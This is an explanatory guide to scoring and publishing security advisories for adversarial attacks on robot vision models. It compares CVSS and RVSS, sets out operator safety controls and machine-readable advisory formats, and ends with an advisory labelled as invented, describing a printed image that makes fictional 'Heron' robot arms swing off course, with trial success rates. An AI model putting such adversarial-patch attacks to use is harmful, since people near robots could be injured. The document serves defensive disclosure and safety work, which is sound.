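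The CVSS score does not reflect how often an attack works. An analyst can record that success depends on particular conditions, but an attack that works 5% of the time gets the same entry as one that works 95% of the time. FIRST also lists threats to life or property among the factors outside the scope of CVSS. Version 4.0 has a safety value for flaws that could predictably cause at least major injuries, but vendors may omit it, and it changes the score only when the operator sets it. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, fills in neither the vendor's value nor the operator's, so the score most people see does not account for injury.

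Suppose one adversarial patch works on two robots that run the same model. One is a tabletop arm with 2 kg of moving parts and a top speed of 0.5 metres per second. The other is a 300 kg mobile robot that drives at 1.5 metres per second through a warehouse where people walk. At those speeds, the arm has 0.25 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²) and the mobile robot has about 340, roughly 1,350 times as much.

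An analyst could describe the attack on either robot as physical and simple, requiring no password or user mistake, and causing a high loss of integrity but no other loss. The score table in Debian's *constants4.py*, part of a free CVSS calculator, then gives a score of 5.1, or medium, for both robots.

| | Tabletop arm | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy at full speed | 0.25 J | About 340 J |
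| Score the vendor publishes | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Score after the operator considers injury | 5.1 | 8.1 |

If the mobile robot's operator records that a collision could cause a major injury, the score rises to 8.1, or high. An operator who relies on the published score would miss this increase. The published score also depends on the vendor's choice of category, because calling the same attack "local" instead of "physical" raises it from 5.1 to 6.9.

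Even a score of 8.1 doesn't distinguish a broken leg from several deaths. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* has a finer scale with four levels: minor injuries at worst, major injuries, one death, and multiple deaths. It also covers damage to equipment and surroundings. CERT/CC expects a supplier to know how its software is commonly used about one step down the supply chain. A base model's developer could therefore judge what its integrators build, but the integrator is better placed to choose the level for a particular robot.

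### The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System

These complaints are not new. Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, proposed a version of CVSS for robots, the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System or RVSS. The team came from Alias Robotics and IOActive. They started from CVSS version 3.0 and made three main changes:

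- Physical access gets a higher value when the robot is in a public place (0.62) than in a restricted one (0.4) or an isolated one (0.2).
- A safety value, *H*, is 0 for no danger, 0.15 for danger to the surroundings and 0.35 for danger to people.
- An age value, *Y*, raises the score of flaws that a manufacturer has left unfixed, by up to half of the part that measures ease of attack.

In the simplest case, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

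Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI × Y

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A) + 1.2H]

AV is the kind of access an attack needs, AC its difficulty, PR the privileges it requires and UI the user's part in it. C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For the hypothetical adversarial patch, which exploits a new flaw in a restricted workplace, exploitability is 1.83. The tabletop arm, which poses no danger to people, has an impact of 3.60 and a score of 5.5. The mobile robot has an impact of 6.29 and a score of 8.2, or 9.2 in a public place. This is a clear improvement because the published scores distinguish the two robots without any work by the operator.

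RVSS has problems of its own. Mayoral Vilches and colleagues compared it with CVSS on four flaws. An educational robot's score fell from 9.1 under CVSS to 7.7 under RVSS, which seems right for a machine that is mostly a toy. But a telepresence robot's score rose from 8.8 to the maximum of 10, the same as industrial arms that can seriously hurt someone, although the team thought it posed little danger. The score for a bug in robot middleware, the software that connects a robot's programs, rose from 0 to 5.9. RVSS has no way to record an attack's success rate either.

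The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) does not seem to have caught on. Eight years after it was proposed, CISA and Universal Robots both scored the PolyScope flaw with CVSS instead. An advisory on a model attack should probably include a CVSS score too, because operators' software is designed to read one, but it should first describe the physical consequence in words.

### What operators can do without the developer

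Industrial sites already have many of the controls they need, because safety engineers have always planned for robots that move when they should not. The main international standard for industrial robot safety, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. The 2025 edition brought in rules for people and robots sharing a workspace from a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also added cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. An integrator who thinks only of network intruders could still overlook an attack that uses a printed image.

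Reducing speed is usually the quickest control to apply. Kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, so slowing the mobile robot from 1.5 to 0.5 metres per second cuts its energy from about 340 joules to under 40. For an arm, 250 millimetres per second is a sensible interim limit, since ISO 10218 has long used it for staff who guide a robot by hand inside its fence. A force limit makes the arm stop when it pushes too hard against something. Both limits belong in the safety controller, but a robot holding a blade can still injure someone with them in place.

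Keeping people out of reach protects them better. A fence can have a gate switch that stops the robot whenever somebody opens it. Without a fence, a laser scanner can stop the robot when a person comes too near. The basic distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s,

where v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the time the system takes to react, t_s the time the robot takes to stop and d_s the distance it covers while stopping. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.4 seconds and a stopping distance of 0.2 metres, S is 1.1 metres, before adding margins for measurement error. The integrator should use the robot's speed limit for v_r and assume that it is heading for the person, because a patch could turn it that way without warning.

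Operators can also control what the camera sees by clearing stickers, posters and screens from the area, putting a plain panel behind the work surface, and limiting who may leave objects there. This suits a machine that handles the same metal part all day, but it won't work for a robot that sorts parcels, since every parcel has printing on it.

A second sensor can check the result without using the model. A scale under a tray can detect a missing item, and a light beam can stop an arm that leaves its permitted area. A second camera that feeds the same visual encoder is a poor choice because one patch might fool both cameras.

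Finally, the emergency stop must work independently of the computer that runs the model. The operator should test it on the day the advisory arrives and check what happens to the load. If the stop cuts power immediately, an arm may drop what it is holding and a two-legged robot may fall on somebody, so a controlled stop is often safer.

A household has few of these options. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless factory trucks. For a home robot, the best advice may be to switch it off when children are nearby.

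### Machine-readable advisories and "not affected" statements

A company with hundreds of robots cannot read every advisory, so CISA also issues each one as a Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) file, which a program can use to compare the affected products with the company's inventory. In the PolyScope file, CISA identifies itself as a "coordinator", lists the versions before 5.25.1 as "known affected", and labels the update a "vendor fix". The file also has a revision history, so a program can detect changes to the advisory.

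Much of this would work for a model. CSAF can record that one product is a component of another, so a file could link Heron to every robot known to contain it. It also has labels for a mitigation and for a flaw with no fix available. But it has no dedicated field for a success rate or number of trials, so the author would have to put those in a free-text note, which a program cannot easily sort or filter.

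Makers can use a related kind of statement, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), to tell customers whether a particular product has a known flaw. The four possible answers are "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A maker that answers "not affected" must give a reason, for example that the vulnerable component is absent. These statements would have helped in the Ripple20 case, where the status of most listed vendors was still unknown at publication.

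An engineer can often establish that software is "not affected" by reading its code. A robot maker can establish this for a robot that does not contain Heron or any related model. If the robot does contain Heron, a few successful runs are not enough evidence for "not affected", and "under investigation" is more accurate. A robot with a new speed limit should remain "affected", with the limit listed as a mitigation, because the model still produces the wrong movement and the next technician may remove the limit.

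"Fixed" also needs care when the fix is a retrained model. The statement should name the attacks that the developer tested.

### Publishing without the developer, and revising later

A developer may refuse to publish an advisory because it doesn't consider the attack a vulnerability or no longer supports the model. In that case, a coordinator is the best publisher because it can present both sides and already has a list of recipients. An integrator can also publish a notice about its own robot without anyone's permission, and it knows the robot's speed, strength and usual surroundings better than the developer does.

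If nobody else will publish an advisory, the finder should. The CSAF standard allows the finder of a flaw to be the publisher, so operators' software can still read the file. The advisory should include the date of the first report (missing from INCIBE's advisories on the Vision 60), a fair summary of the developer's reply and the evidence for each affected robot. A finder who has tested only two robots should not guess about the other thirty-eight.

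The publisher should revise the advisory at once if somebody uses the attack, if the code or image becomes public, or if a recommended control turns out not to work. Correcting a wrong version number is equally urgent, as the Eufy correction showed. New test results can wait for a monthly update. Each revision should begin with what changed, so that an operator who has already set a speed limit can see in a few seconds whether to do anything more. If the developer is retraining the model, the advisory should give a date for the next update, even if there may be nothing to add.

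### A specimen advisory

> **INVENTED EXAMPLE (Heron, the robots and all the figures are fictional). HERON-01, version 1, 12 January 2027.** A printed image in the camera's view can make Heron-based robot arms swing off course, which could cause major injury to anyone within reach. Operators should now keep people out of reach, limit speed to 250 mm/s in the safety controller, remove unfamiliar prints and screens from view, and test the emergency stop. If the arm swings unexpectedly, they should stop it, photograph the scene and tell their supplier. The problem affects Heron 1.0 to 1.2 and the Packer A and Packer B arms, and all other robots built on Heron are under investigation. An attacker needs to place a postcard-sized print on or near the work surface, but doesn't need a login or contact with the robot. In box-packing tests under indoor lighting, the image caused 171 failures in 200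 simulated trials of Heron 1.2 (12 with a harmless picture), 16 in 20 on a real Packer A arm (1 with a harmless picture), and 11 in 20 on a real Packer B arm (2 with a harmless picture). There is no fix yet. The developer expects a retrained model in June, but it may not resist other images. There are no known attacks, and the image and code are not public. The CVSS 4.0 base score is 5.1, or 8.1 where people work within reach. The developer was notified on 13 December 2026, and the next update is due on 12 February 2027.
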